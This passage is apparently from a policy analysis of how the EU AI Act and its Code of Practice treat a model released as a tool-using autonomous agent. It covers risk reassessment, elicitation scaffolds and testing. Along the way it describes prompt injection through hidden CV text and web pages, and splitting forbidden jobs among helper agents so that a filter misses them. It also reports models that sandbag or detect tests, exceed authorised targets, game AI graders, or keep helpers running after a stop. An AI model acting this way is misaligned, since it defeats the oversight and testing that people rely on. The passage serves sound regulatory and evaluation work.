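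Now suppose the developer sold the agent only as a coding tool. If the employer uses it to filter job applications, the employer changes the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c). The developer is no longer the provider of that system. The employer would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, even though it didn't build the agent.

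Article 25(2) is meant to help such an employer by requiring the original provider to cooperate. Since the Omnibus, the article has listed what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The developer might have to disclose how often, in tests, the September agent invented facts about people. It might also have to provide a test account where the employer could run old applications and compare the results for men and women.

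The developer can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that does so anyway still becomes the provider, but it loses its right to the documents and access. After December 2027, the employer would struggle to lawfully use the agent for hiring.

Under the draft guidelines and Article 25(2), the exclusions that keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk category will usually also end its maker's duty to hand anything over. The new list therefore mostly helps customers of narrower products whose makers did not forbid high-risk uses.

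It is also unclear how much an employer must do to change the agent's intended purpose. Setting up the agent to process every application the company receives seems enough, but a manager who once pastes in five CVs is a harder case. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle this.

If the downstream company sold a hiring agent built on the March model, it would be the high-risk provider from the start. Article 25(4) would require it to have a written agreement with the model's developer on the information and technical access needed to comply. It would need similar agreements with its tool suppliers, except those that offer their tools publicly under a free and open-source licence. The developer could not use the exclusion in Article 25(2) to avoid this duty, though it could refuse to sell to hiring companies.

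### What high-risk status would require

Several of the requirements for high-risk systems fit badly with long unsupervised runs.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A provider can test the hiring agent's shortlists, for example by running it on a thousand old applications and checking whether equally qualified men and women are shortlisted at similar rates. The steps the agent takes to produce a shortlist are harder to test. On one run it may read only the CVs, while on another it may look up applicants online and learn that one is pregnant. A threshold for the final list could easily miss this. Since Article 9 favours removing risks by design, the provider might have to remove the agent's browser, which is one of its selling points.

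Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The more autonomous the system, the stronger these measures must be. A recruiter who spent five minutes checking each of the 400 applications would need more than 33 hours, about four times as long as the agent's longest session. A recruiter who checks only the twenty chosen candidates will miss any good applicant the agent wrongly rejected. A stop button does little good if the agent has already emailed 150 rejections.

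Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every step, so it doesn't rule out long runs. There would be a reasonable case that an agent complies if it sorts applications for hours but holds every rejection until a person has decided. It is less clear whether that person could check only a sample of the rejections.

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life and withstand errors and attacks, including inputs designed to make the model make mistakes. For example, a job applicant could hide white text in a CV telling the agent to rank them first. If the agent also browses the web, any page it opens could contain similar instructions.

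Article 15 also requires the provider of a system that keeps learning after release to prevent biased outputs from influencing its later inputs. If an agent notes that graduates of one university did well and later favours them, it creates the kind of feedback loop the rule is meant to prevent. The provider could still argue that the agent doesn't keep learning, because its weights stay fixed.

Frequent updates add to the difficulty. An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose is a substantial modification and requires a new conformity assessment. Providers can describe planned changes in advance, but it is hard to describe how an agent will behave with a model that doesn't exist yet.

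A transitional rule may exempt some older systems unless their design changes significantly. The Commission's draft sets the cutoff at 2 August 2026, the original start date of the Annex III rules, and the September agent came out weeks later. If the cutoff moved with the start date, the agent would be exempt until its design changed significantly, which might happen soon for a product that regularly gets new tools.

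### What applies already

The bans in Article 5 apply to every AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. An employer that used the agent to infer its staff's emotions from video calls, without a medical or safety reason, would be breaking the law today. The ban on manipulation matters for agents that sell or negotiate. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, even if nobody intended the distortion.

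Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS. They cover AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break these rules without intending such output if the system's capabilities or design make the output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. So a developer whose agent can generate images should already have such safeguards.

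The Commission published guidelines on Article 50's transparency duties only thirteen days before those duties took effect in August 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Providers must design systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people are told, at first contact at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The September agent's user knows it is AI, but a job applicant who receives an email from it may not. If sending emails is one of the agent's advertised functions, its developer should make it identify itself as AI to outsiders as well.

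Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. A company that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Articles that an agent posts without human review wouldn't qualify for this exception.

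### Use on one track, capability on the other

If the developer sells the September agent only for coding and consistently excludes every Annex III use, no high-risk duties would apply to it, even though the same software skills could help someone carry out a cyberattack. That danger falls under the rules for the model, which depend on the model's capabilities. By contrast, a simple program that only ranks CVs is a high-risk system but may contain no general-purpose model.

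| Product | Duties for the system | Duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
| September agent, sold only for coding | Bans and transparency | All duties for a model with systemic risk |
| September agent, sold for any task with no exclusions | Bans and transparency, plus high-risk duties from December 2027 on the Commission's draft reading | All duties for a model with systemic risk |
| CV ranker built on a small single-purpose model | Bans and any transparency duties that apply, plus high-risk duties from December 2027 | None |

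A coding agent could still be high-risk if its provider intended it as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. Otherwise the Commission has limited power to classify coding agents as high-risk. Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, and software development isn't one of them. When it considers adding a use, it must take into account how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. Unless lawmakers change the Act, the model's provider is mainly responsible for working out what harm a coding agent could do in an eight-hour session.

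## Deciding whether new tools or autonomy reopen the EU risk assessment

Before releasing its model in March, the developer completed a full risk assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report justifying the outcome. The developer has signed the Code, which determines whether that work still covers the September agent. The Code sets out what signatories should do when a model changes, and new tools can count as a change, but it has no specific rule for agent releases.

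### One model, many versions

Recital (b) limits the Code to models, "and not AI systems", and under the Act a browser or a control loop belongs to the system. A developer might therefore conclude that adding tools to an agent without changing the model's weights changes nothing the Code covers.

The glossary undercuts this argument. In it, Samwald and colleagues explain that one model can exist in many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes, with different safeguards or "with access to different tools". The browser is system software, but the March model with a browser is a version of the March model, and the developer has to assess what that version can do. An appendix on the sources of systemic risk supports this reading, since it lists access to tools, computing power and the level of human oversight.

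In a risk assessment, "model" means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. The September agent probably runs on the developer's most advanced version, and if it sells well, that version will be widely used too. Gardhouse and colleagues also read the Code as covering agents, and think testers must examine how a model behaves when it takes sequences of actions with tools, as well as how it answers single requests.

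When a signatory compares one model with another, the word refers only to a single version. This narrower meaning matters for an exemption discussed below.

The Code therefore fits the European Commission's view that the September agent doesn't contain a new model. The developer must check whether its existing Model Report is still valid, but it doesn't have to write a new one.

### Trigger points the developer chooses

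Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess their models continuously. This includes running "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated benchmarks, which don't have to meet the standards of a full assessment. Each developer sets the trigger points for these tests and must describe and justify them in its framework. The Code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it runs) or affordances.

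These are only suggestions, and a developer's choice of trigger can determine whether an agent gets the light tests. One developer might run them whenever training compute has grown fourfold, which the September agent's small amount of extra training would never trigger. Another might run them before any release that lets the model execute code or work for more than an hour without approval, and the September agent would meet both conditions. The first developer would have trouble justifying its choice, because the framework has to be state of the art, but nothing in Measure 1.2 expressly forbids it.

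METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) for a hypothetical developer and based it mainly on the Code. The framework provides for trigger points throughout development and deployment. It also lists tool use, running many copies in parallel and a lack of oversight among the affordances a developer should consider. METR warns that the example may not fully adhere to the Code.

The light tests are a form of screening. If the results are worrying, the developer has to broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one. The developer also uses information from monitoring after release and from serious incidents to make this decision. A developer that never reaches one of its trigger points may still have to update the Model Report, because that duty doesn't depend on them.

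### When the Model Report no longer holds

Under the main test, in Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for calling the risks acceptable has been "materially undermined".

The test depends less on the size of a change than on which part of the report's argument it affects. Suppose the March report argued that the model couldn't carry out a long cyberattack because it lost track of its work after about twenty steps. A scaffold that keeps notes in files could defeat that argument without adding new tools. If the report argued instead that the model didn't know enough about software flaws, the notes would probably make little difference.

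Samwald and colleagues give five examples of grounds for an update:

- one of the conditions that the developer itself listed as invalidating its justification has come true;
- the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances "have changed or will change materially", for example through further training, additional tools or more inference compute;
- people's use of the model, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially;
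- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because testing methods have improved a great deal.

An agent release could easily meet the first three. Because the examples include changes that "will" happen, a developer planning an agent has to check before launch whether its report still holds.

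The conditions in the first example come from Measure 7.2(2), which requires every Model Report to set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The developer therefore writes its own triggers for a new assessment. A condition such as "a customer can run the model for more than an hour without a person approving its actions" would be more useful than "the model becomes much more capable", which would be hard to apply. But the developer has a reason to keep its conditions few and vague, since each precise one could force it to do a new assessment at an inconvenient time.

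Other parts of the report make that harder to get away with. The developer must explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into systems. It must also describe, in general terms, how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. The AI Office could compare the plans in the March report with the product released in September.

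Gradual changes count as well. Suppose a developer extends its agent's longest session from 30 minutes to one hour, then to two, four and eight. The developer might consider each step minor, but together they let the agent run sixteen times as long. Because Measure 7.6 concerns the justification in the report, the sensible baseline for judging a change is what the developer assumed when it last wrote that justification.

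If the justification has been materially undermined, the developer must repeat the full process of identifying the systemic risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and reassess. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Adding code execution, for example, may require new work on cyberattacks but not change most of the March findings on how persuasively the model writes.

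### The six-month update

Some reports need updating even if nothing has undermined them. For a model among its most capable on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on the full process. There are three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report;
- the signatory will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
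- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

In the running example, the March report is due for an update in September anyway, unless the developer has since released clearly better models or one of the exceptions applies. The exception for unchanged models doesn't apply, because the agent release changes the model's affordances. So the developer will probably have to revisit its assessment that autumn whatever it decides about the tools. The decision mostly affects whether it has to finish before the launch.

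### Before the launch or after it

If a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the developer has to complete the full assessment and the updated report before making that change available on the market. In other cases, it should finish "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for the update. The Code doesn't set a number of days.

A developer that wraps an existing model in a scaffold would have only a weak argument for using the looser deadline. It could argue that the scaffold changes how the model is integrated into a system, and so isn't a deliberate change "to a model". But the Code mentions additional tools as a way in which a model's own affordances change, and the glossary treats a model with different tools as a different version. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk,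 and an exception for a developer's own scaffold would let the developer launch its most powerful products before assessing them.

The same reasoning should apply to tools that the developer offers to other companies. A developer that adds a code-running service to its API has deliberately given the model a new affordance, even though customers decide whether to turn it on.

The developer doesn't choose the downstream company's own tools and may not know about them. The developer has to act once it learns of a material change, for example from monitoring. By then, the downstream company may have been selling its agent for weeks, and nothing in the Code requires that company to wait.

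| What happens | When the developer must finish a full assessment |
|---|---|
| The developer launches an agent whose tools materially undermine its last report | Before the launch |
| The developer adds a tool to its API with the same effect | Before it offers the tool |
| A downstream company adds tools that have the same effect | Within a reasonable time after the developer becomes aware |
| A better testing method shows that earlier results were far too low | Within a reasonable time after the developer becomes aware |
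| Six months pass since the last report on one of its most capable models | By the end of the six months, unless an exception applies |

Measure 7.7 sets a separate deadline for sending the report to the AI Office. The Office must have the first Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and any updated report within five business days of the company's internal approval. If the developer approves an update on Monday 14 September 2026 and launches the agent that afternoon, the AI Office may not see the updated report until Monday 21 September.

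The developer can delay a report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, with its justification and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. Fifteen business days from 14 September would be 5 October. The wording could also mean that the 15 days are added to the usual five, in which case the deadline would be 12 October.

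The AI Office doesn't approve an agent before its launch. The developer has to complete its assessment by then, but the AI Office may not read it until thousands of customers are using the product.

### Can an agent count as "similarly safe"?

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, describes the case the drafters had in mind. If a company trains a large, a medium and a small model together, shows that the large one is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them.

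The developer of a model with this status doesn't need to have it tested by independent external evaluators, give outside evaluators free access for monitoring, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the status covers every identified systemic risk, the six-month updates aren't required either. The developer must still update a report whose justification no longer holds.

A developer might try to use this exemption for an agent if it added only a scaffold and left the weights unchanged. Because "model" means a single version in comparisons, the developer could compare the version with tools to the March version without them. The March version looks like a suitable "safe reference model" because it has been through a full assessment, the AI Office has its Model Report, and the developer knows it well. The agent version would then have to meet three conditions for each systemic risk.

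One condition is that the developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the risk could come about. A model that can only write text might help a criminal plan an attack on a hospital's network, while one that can run code for hours might carry out much of the attack itself. That looks like a materially different scenario.

Another condition is that the new version must score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. If the weights haven't changed, the new version trivially meets this condition when the developer tests both versions without tools. Suppose the model solves 12 of 100 hacking puzzles in March and about 12 in September. If it could run code and retry, it might solve 40. The relevant score is 40, because the Code requires the developer to run these benchmarks under the same measure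 as its other evaluations, which must match the model's expected use, including its tools. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a paper on whether benchmarks can support compliance with the Act, explains why a score like the 12 would mislead. A model's affordances depend on its interface and users as well as on the model itself.

The remaining condition decides most cases. There must be no known difference in characteristics, which under the Code include affordances, that the developer could reasonably foresee causing a material increase in the risk. An agent that can only read a user's calendar could meet this condition. One that runs code unsupervised for eight hours almost certainly can't meet it for cyberattack risk, even if its weights are identical. It might qualify for another risk that its tools hardly affect, but the six-month updates would still be required.

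The March version may also be unsuitable as the reference because its customers can already add tools through the API. If tests of the September agent show that tools make the model dangerous, the March version may be dangerous too. A model can't be a safe reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If the March version lost that status, any smaller model that had relied on it would need another reference model within six months or have to meet the Code's requirements in full.

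### If the March report already assumed the tools

Suppose the testers in March gave the model a browser, a place to run code, helper agents and eight hours per task, and the developer listed these conditions in the Model Report and used the results to justify the release. The September agent's tools then don't undermine that justification, because the developer has already assessed what the agent gives customers.

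Measure 7.6 lists a material change in the affordances on the market as a ground for an update, but only as an example of a reason to believe that a justification has been undermined. A change the justification already allowed for isn't such a reason, though a strict regulator could disagree. Even if an update were required, the developer could reuse most of its March work.

The developer would still have to check the extra training, since Measure 7.6 lists further training alongside tools. It could run a light test comparing the old and new weights inside the same scaffold. The March assessment had to include a safety margin for uncertainties, such as later improvements in capability and tests that missed some of what the model could do. If the new scores stay well inside that margin, the developer has a good case for launching without another full assessment.

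The developer would also need to check that its safeguards work in the new setting. For example, a filter might have caught dangerous requests in March by examining one message at a time, but an agent can divide a job among its helpers so that no single message looks dangerous. If the March testers never tried this, the report covered the tools but not their effect on the filter.

### If it did not

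Now suppose the testers mostly asked questions in a chat window, and the developer argued in its report that the model couldn't complete an attack because it couldn't run code. The September agent can run code, so that argument no longer holds. The developer must carry out the full assessment and update its report before the launch. If the risks are unacceptable, it can't release the agent as planned, but it could add safeguards, remove code execution or offer the agent only to vetted customers, and then assess it again.

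Even if the developer cancels the launch, it must update the report within a reasonable time. The downstream company and others can already connect the March model to a code interpreter, which gives the developer reasonable grounds to doubt its justification for a model that is on sale. It may have to restrict access until the update is done.

The March report may have been inadequate even before the September release. The Code requires evaluations to match the integrations that a signatory has planned or considered. They must also match those it knows people use with similar models, unless it can exclude similar use of its own model. METR's example framework, from August 2025, cites OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT Agent. A developer that tested only a chatbot seven months later would struggle to show that it couldn't have foreseen agents.

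I expect most real cases to fall in between. The testers might have used a browser and code execution but stopped each run after an hour and left out the helper agents. Nobody can tell from the documents alone whether running for eight hours with several helpers would make a material difference, so the developer needs at least a light test.

METR's example of a risk tier for cyberattacks shows how such a result could inform the decision. A model reaches the tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose the model managed three-hour challenges in March. If it manages four-hour challenges with the September scaffold, it is still some way from the tier, and the justification may still hold. If it manages seven-hour challenges, little of the safety margin is left, and the developer should reopen the assessment even though the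 model hasn't reached the tier. If it manages nine-hour challenges, it has entered the tier. Under METR's example, the developer would have to put safeguards in place before releasing the agent, including verifying the identity of customers who want advanced hacking abilities.

### Who judges what is material

These decisions depend heavily on the words "materially" and "reasonable", neither of which the glossary defines. The developer initially decides how they apply to its own product. If it concludes that new tools don't undermine its report, the Code doesn't require it to tell the AI Office. The Office might find out only from the next six-month update.

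The developer's discretion has limits. "Reasonable grounds" is best read as an objective standard, so a company couldn't escape it by avoiding tests that might produce unfavorable results. Signatories must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments so they can show the AI Office on request that they followed the Code. Leaving an assessment closed seems to be such a decision, and a careful developer would write down which parts of the March report it checked and why it thought they still held.

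It matters who in the company decides whether to reopen the risk assessment. The Code offers signatories a model for showing that they have divided responsibilities properly. Under this model, the executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, including risk assessments, must not also run research or product development. A head of product who wants to release an agent therefore shouldn't be the one to conclude that nothing important has changed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for this division of responsibilities, which the Commission considers the area most in need of clarification.

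The AI Office has begun to use its new powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. These could help here, since an employee or a customer may know that an agent does things the last risk assessment didn't cover. But the Office can't check every release closely, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

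Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that more access won't solve the problem by itself, because providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. Her criticism is slightly overstated for signatories, who must describe in the Model Report how they decided to proceed with a model. It fits better when a developer decides not to update its report, because then there is no new report to describe the decision in.

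The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found a similar weakness for biological risks. Its *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concludes that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document these risks. Their evaluations have focused on standard releases and have less consistently covered other settings that could materially change the risk, such as programmes that give trusted users special access. GovAI also sees little evidence of how providers respond to worrying findings before and after release.

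The AI Office could reduce the uncertainty without rewriting the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret it in line with the Office's guidance. For example, it could state that code execution is a material change unless the last assessment tested it. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs asked for such continuing guidance in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on what "materially" means for tools and session lengths.

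### Companies that have not signed

A company that hasn't signed the Code has no Model Report to update and isn't bound by the Code's time limits, including the six-month deadline. The Act's own duties still apply, and they continue after release. If the company's new agent creates a systemic risk that the company never assessed, not having signed the Code is no defense.

It would have to show that its own method for deciding when to reassess is good enough. It could, for example, run a fixed set of tests before every release that adds a tool or allows longer sessions, and do a full assessment if any score rises by more than a set amount. That would be stricter than Measure 7.6 in one respect, because it would leave less room to argue about whether a change is material.

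GovAI notes that the Code still informs the Commission's assessment of the alternatives that non-signatories choose. The law firm Bristows says that non-signatories may also receive more requests from the AI Office for access to evaluate their models. A non-signatory that launches an agent without reassessing the model might therefore have to defend that decision sooner than a signatory would.

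## Assessing the model again with its tools

If the developer concludes that the September agent's tools have undermined its March justification, it must go through the Code's full process again before the launch. Most of the new work is analysing the risks, because the developer has to find out what the model can do with its tools.

### Risks that agents add

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, such as major accidents or threats to privacy and economic security. For this search, Samwald and colleagues list possible sources of risk in Appendix 1.3, and many of them describe agents:

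- **Capabilities:** working autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools and evading human oversight.
- **Propensities:** acting against what people intended, disregarding the law, and colluding or clashing with other AI models.
- **Affordances:** access to tools, computing power and other AI systems, the ability to run many copies at once, and a low level of human oversight.

Helper agents matter both as tools the model can use and as other AI systems it interacts with. A helper that misreads a web page can pass the mistake on to the main agent, which may build hours of work on it.

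For each risk, the developer must then write scenarios describing how the harm could come about. The Code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. A useful method is to go through the steps of a harmful plan and identify which ones a person had to do in March and which the agent can now do alone.

In a cyberattack, the agent can run the commands itself, and its helpers can work on several targets at once. For a biological weapon, the agent could read hundreds of papers and run analysis software, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work, so the tools probably increase the risk less.

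Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For example, a user might stop an agent while a helper it started keeps working. On manipulation, the Code focuses on large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, especially where people don't notice the influence. An agent with a browser could research an official's interests and tailor messages to that person over several sessions.

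### What the tests have to match

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities in testing. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model hides one. Samwald and colleagues mention adjusting the computing time, scaffold, tools and prompts, and training the model further.

The first of two minimum requirements is that testers match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the developer's scenarios. If a scenario involves a criminal gang with good programmers, the testers need a scaffold at least as good as the gang could build. The Code doesn't say how skilled such a gang would be. Its separate rules on protecting model weights describe outside attackers roughly as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which could serve as a rough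 guide.

Testers must also set up the model to match its expected use, for instance with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. Expected use includes integrations the developer has only considered, such as an agent that the product team proposed and then shelved. It also includes integrations the developer knows are used with similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model.

A developer that sells access through an API can rarely rule that out, because customers can connect the model to tools on their own computers.

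If the downstream company connects the model to an industrial control tool that nobody else uses and doesn't tell the developer, the developer has no duty to match that tool when assessing the model. The Code encourages agreements to share such information but doesn't require them.

### How much the setup changes a score

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, shows how much this can matter. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than a typical human player.

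ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tests models in two scaffolds, which differ mainly in memory. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called a provider adapter, uses features from the model's developer that preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). It reached that score with the adapter and got 70.3% in the standard scaffold, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had an even larger gap, scoring 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it.

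ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has more detail on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which testers ran at six levels of reasoning effort. Four of them show the pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, the model scored 34 points higher than it did in the standard scaffold at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, so a better test setup doesn't necessarily cost more.

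Earlier work on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, suggests the same. The model scored 7.8% in the official scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after each action, The Decoder reported. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining that reasoning and condensing older material roughly tripled the model's scores.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights.

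Part of that gain may come from the study's design. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The team could also have studied the public games while building the scaffold. Neither is likely to explain a sevenfold increase. Keeping the better of two attempts inflates a benchmark score, but it is a reasonable way to represent a hacker, who can fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

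Puzzle games are very different from cyberattacks, and ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and closed goals. A better scaffold probably helps most when a model loses track of a long task, and less when it lacks the knowledge to do the task. Still, the results show that a low score can reflect the test setup more than the model's ability.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard scaffold, since it wants to compare companies' models on equal terms. But a risk assessment needs to show what a model can do when customers use it, so the scaffold they will use matters more. Developers already accept this when they advertise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9% score, while The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasized the 62.7%. A company that markets a model on its best scaffold can hardly justify using a weaker one to test for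 dangerous abilities.

### What the March tests could have covered

Even without a finished agent in March, the developer could have tested a rough version, or tested the model with the browsers and code interpreters that people were already using with similar models.

Zeng and colleagues published their scaffold in July 2026, so a developer testing in March couldn't have used it. The Code deals with later advances like this partly through the safety margin and partly through later tests. A margin of a few percentage points would have been too small to cover a jump like GPT-5.6 Sol's.

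Testers can better approximate the future product by trying several scaffolds instead of one. If a model's score barely changes between a simple loop and an elaborate scaffold, the result will probably hold for later scaffolds. If the score doubles, the next scaffold may well raise it again, and the developer should treat the March figure as a lower bound.

### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The Code lists this ability among its risk sources and counts deliberately underperforming in tests, often called sandbagging, as a form of deception.

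Realistic tests are harder to build for agents than for chatbots, because an eight-hour test needs believable files, websites and colleagues who answer emails, not just a believable question. An agent that finds only three messages in an office mailbox could easily tell that it is being tested.

Testers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, but this is becoming less reliable. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by ptd (2026) in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, the model can do harder tasks without visible reasoning than its predecessors could. So a log that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

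The developer can vary how realistic the test setting looks and check whether the agent behaves differently. It can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the copy does much better, the original test probably missed an ability, either because the model was hiding it or because the prompts were poor.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. In a test of whether an agent respects its limits, an AI grader could therefore make the opposite error and rate the agent as safer than it is. This is one person's impression of one model, but having people read a sample of the full logs is a sensible precaution.

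### Time and outside evaluators

Evaluation teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Samwald and colleagues say at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. For a launch on Monday 14 September 2026, testing would have to start by Monday 17 August.

Running the tests may take little of that time. Fifty tasks, each run five times for eight hours, add up to 2,000 hours, but a hundred copies working in parallel would finish in about a day. Building the test environments and reading the logs takes much longer. The Code also calls for enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. If the test browser crashes on every login page, for example, an agent can look harmless because it couldn't begin the tasks.

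The 20 days are a guide, and the time needed depends on the risk and how new the method is. Rerunning an automated benchmark from March could reasonably take less. Giving testers only one week for a developer's first eight-hour sessions with helper agents would be much harder to justify.

Outside evaluators must test the model too, and they should get the same access and time as the internal team. Where appropriate, that includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their express permission. If outside evaluators had only a chat window in March, their findings won't cover what the agent can do with code execution, so the outside evaluation needs to be repeated with that tool.

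The September agent is unlikely to count as similarly safe for cyber offence, so the developer can go without independent external evaluators only if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. One way to search is a public call open for 20 business days. To leave another 20 business days for testing, that call would have to open by 20 July. If the search fails, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

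### A test plan for the September agent

Whether the developer can reuse a March result depends on whether the tools or the extra training could have changed it. The Code doesn't prescribe the tests below, but they would cover the main changes:

| Area | What to test in September | What may carry over from March |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Old and new weights on the same benchmarks, in the same scaffold | The benchmarks and the old scores |
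| Cyber offence | Attacks on practice networks, with all tools and helpers, for up to eight hours | Tests of knowledge about software flaws |
| CBRN | Planning by novices who have the agent, compared with novices who have only a web search | Tests of scientific knowledge |
| Loss of control | Impossible tasks, stray passwords and stop commands | Very little, if March tests used only a chat window |
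| Harmful manipulation | Research on simulated people, followed by long exchanges with them | Ratings of how persuasive single texts are |
| Safeguards | Forbidden jobs split among helpers, and instructions hidden in web pages | Tests of the filter on single messages |

The comparison of old and new weights comes first, because the other March results can still apply only if the extra training changed the model little. If the extra training noticeably improved the model's chemistry knowledge, the March knowledge tests for chemical risk are also out of date.

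The developer should run the cyber tests both with and without safeguards, because the Model Report has to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model.

OpenAI has published results from a test that would fit the loss-of-control row. The test gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The result for GPT-6 Astra is encouraging, but it comes from a single kind of test. Mowshowitz found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, often took on more than the user had asked for. Such results may not hold after further training, which is a reason to repeat the test on the September weights.

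The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour. The office shop that Anthropic's Claude ran shows why long runs matter, since a test of only the first few orders would have missed its failures. Gardhouse and colleagues write that, in the first phase, the agent initially found products that people wanted and adjusted its stock. By the end of the month, it had lost money, repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer.

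### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

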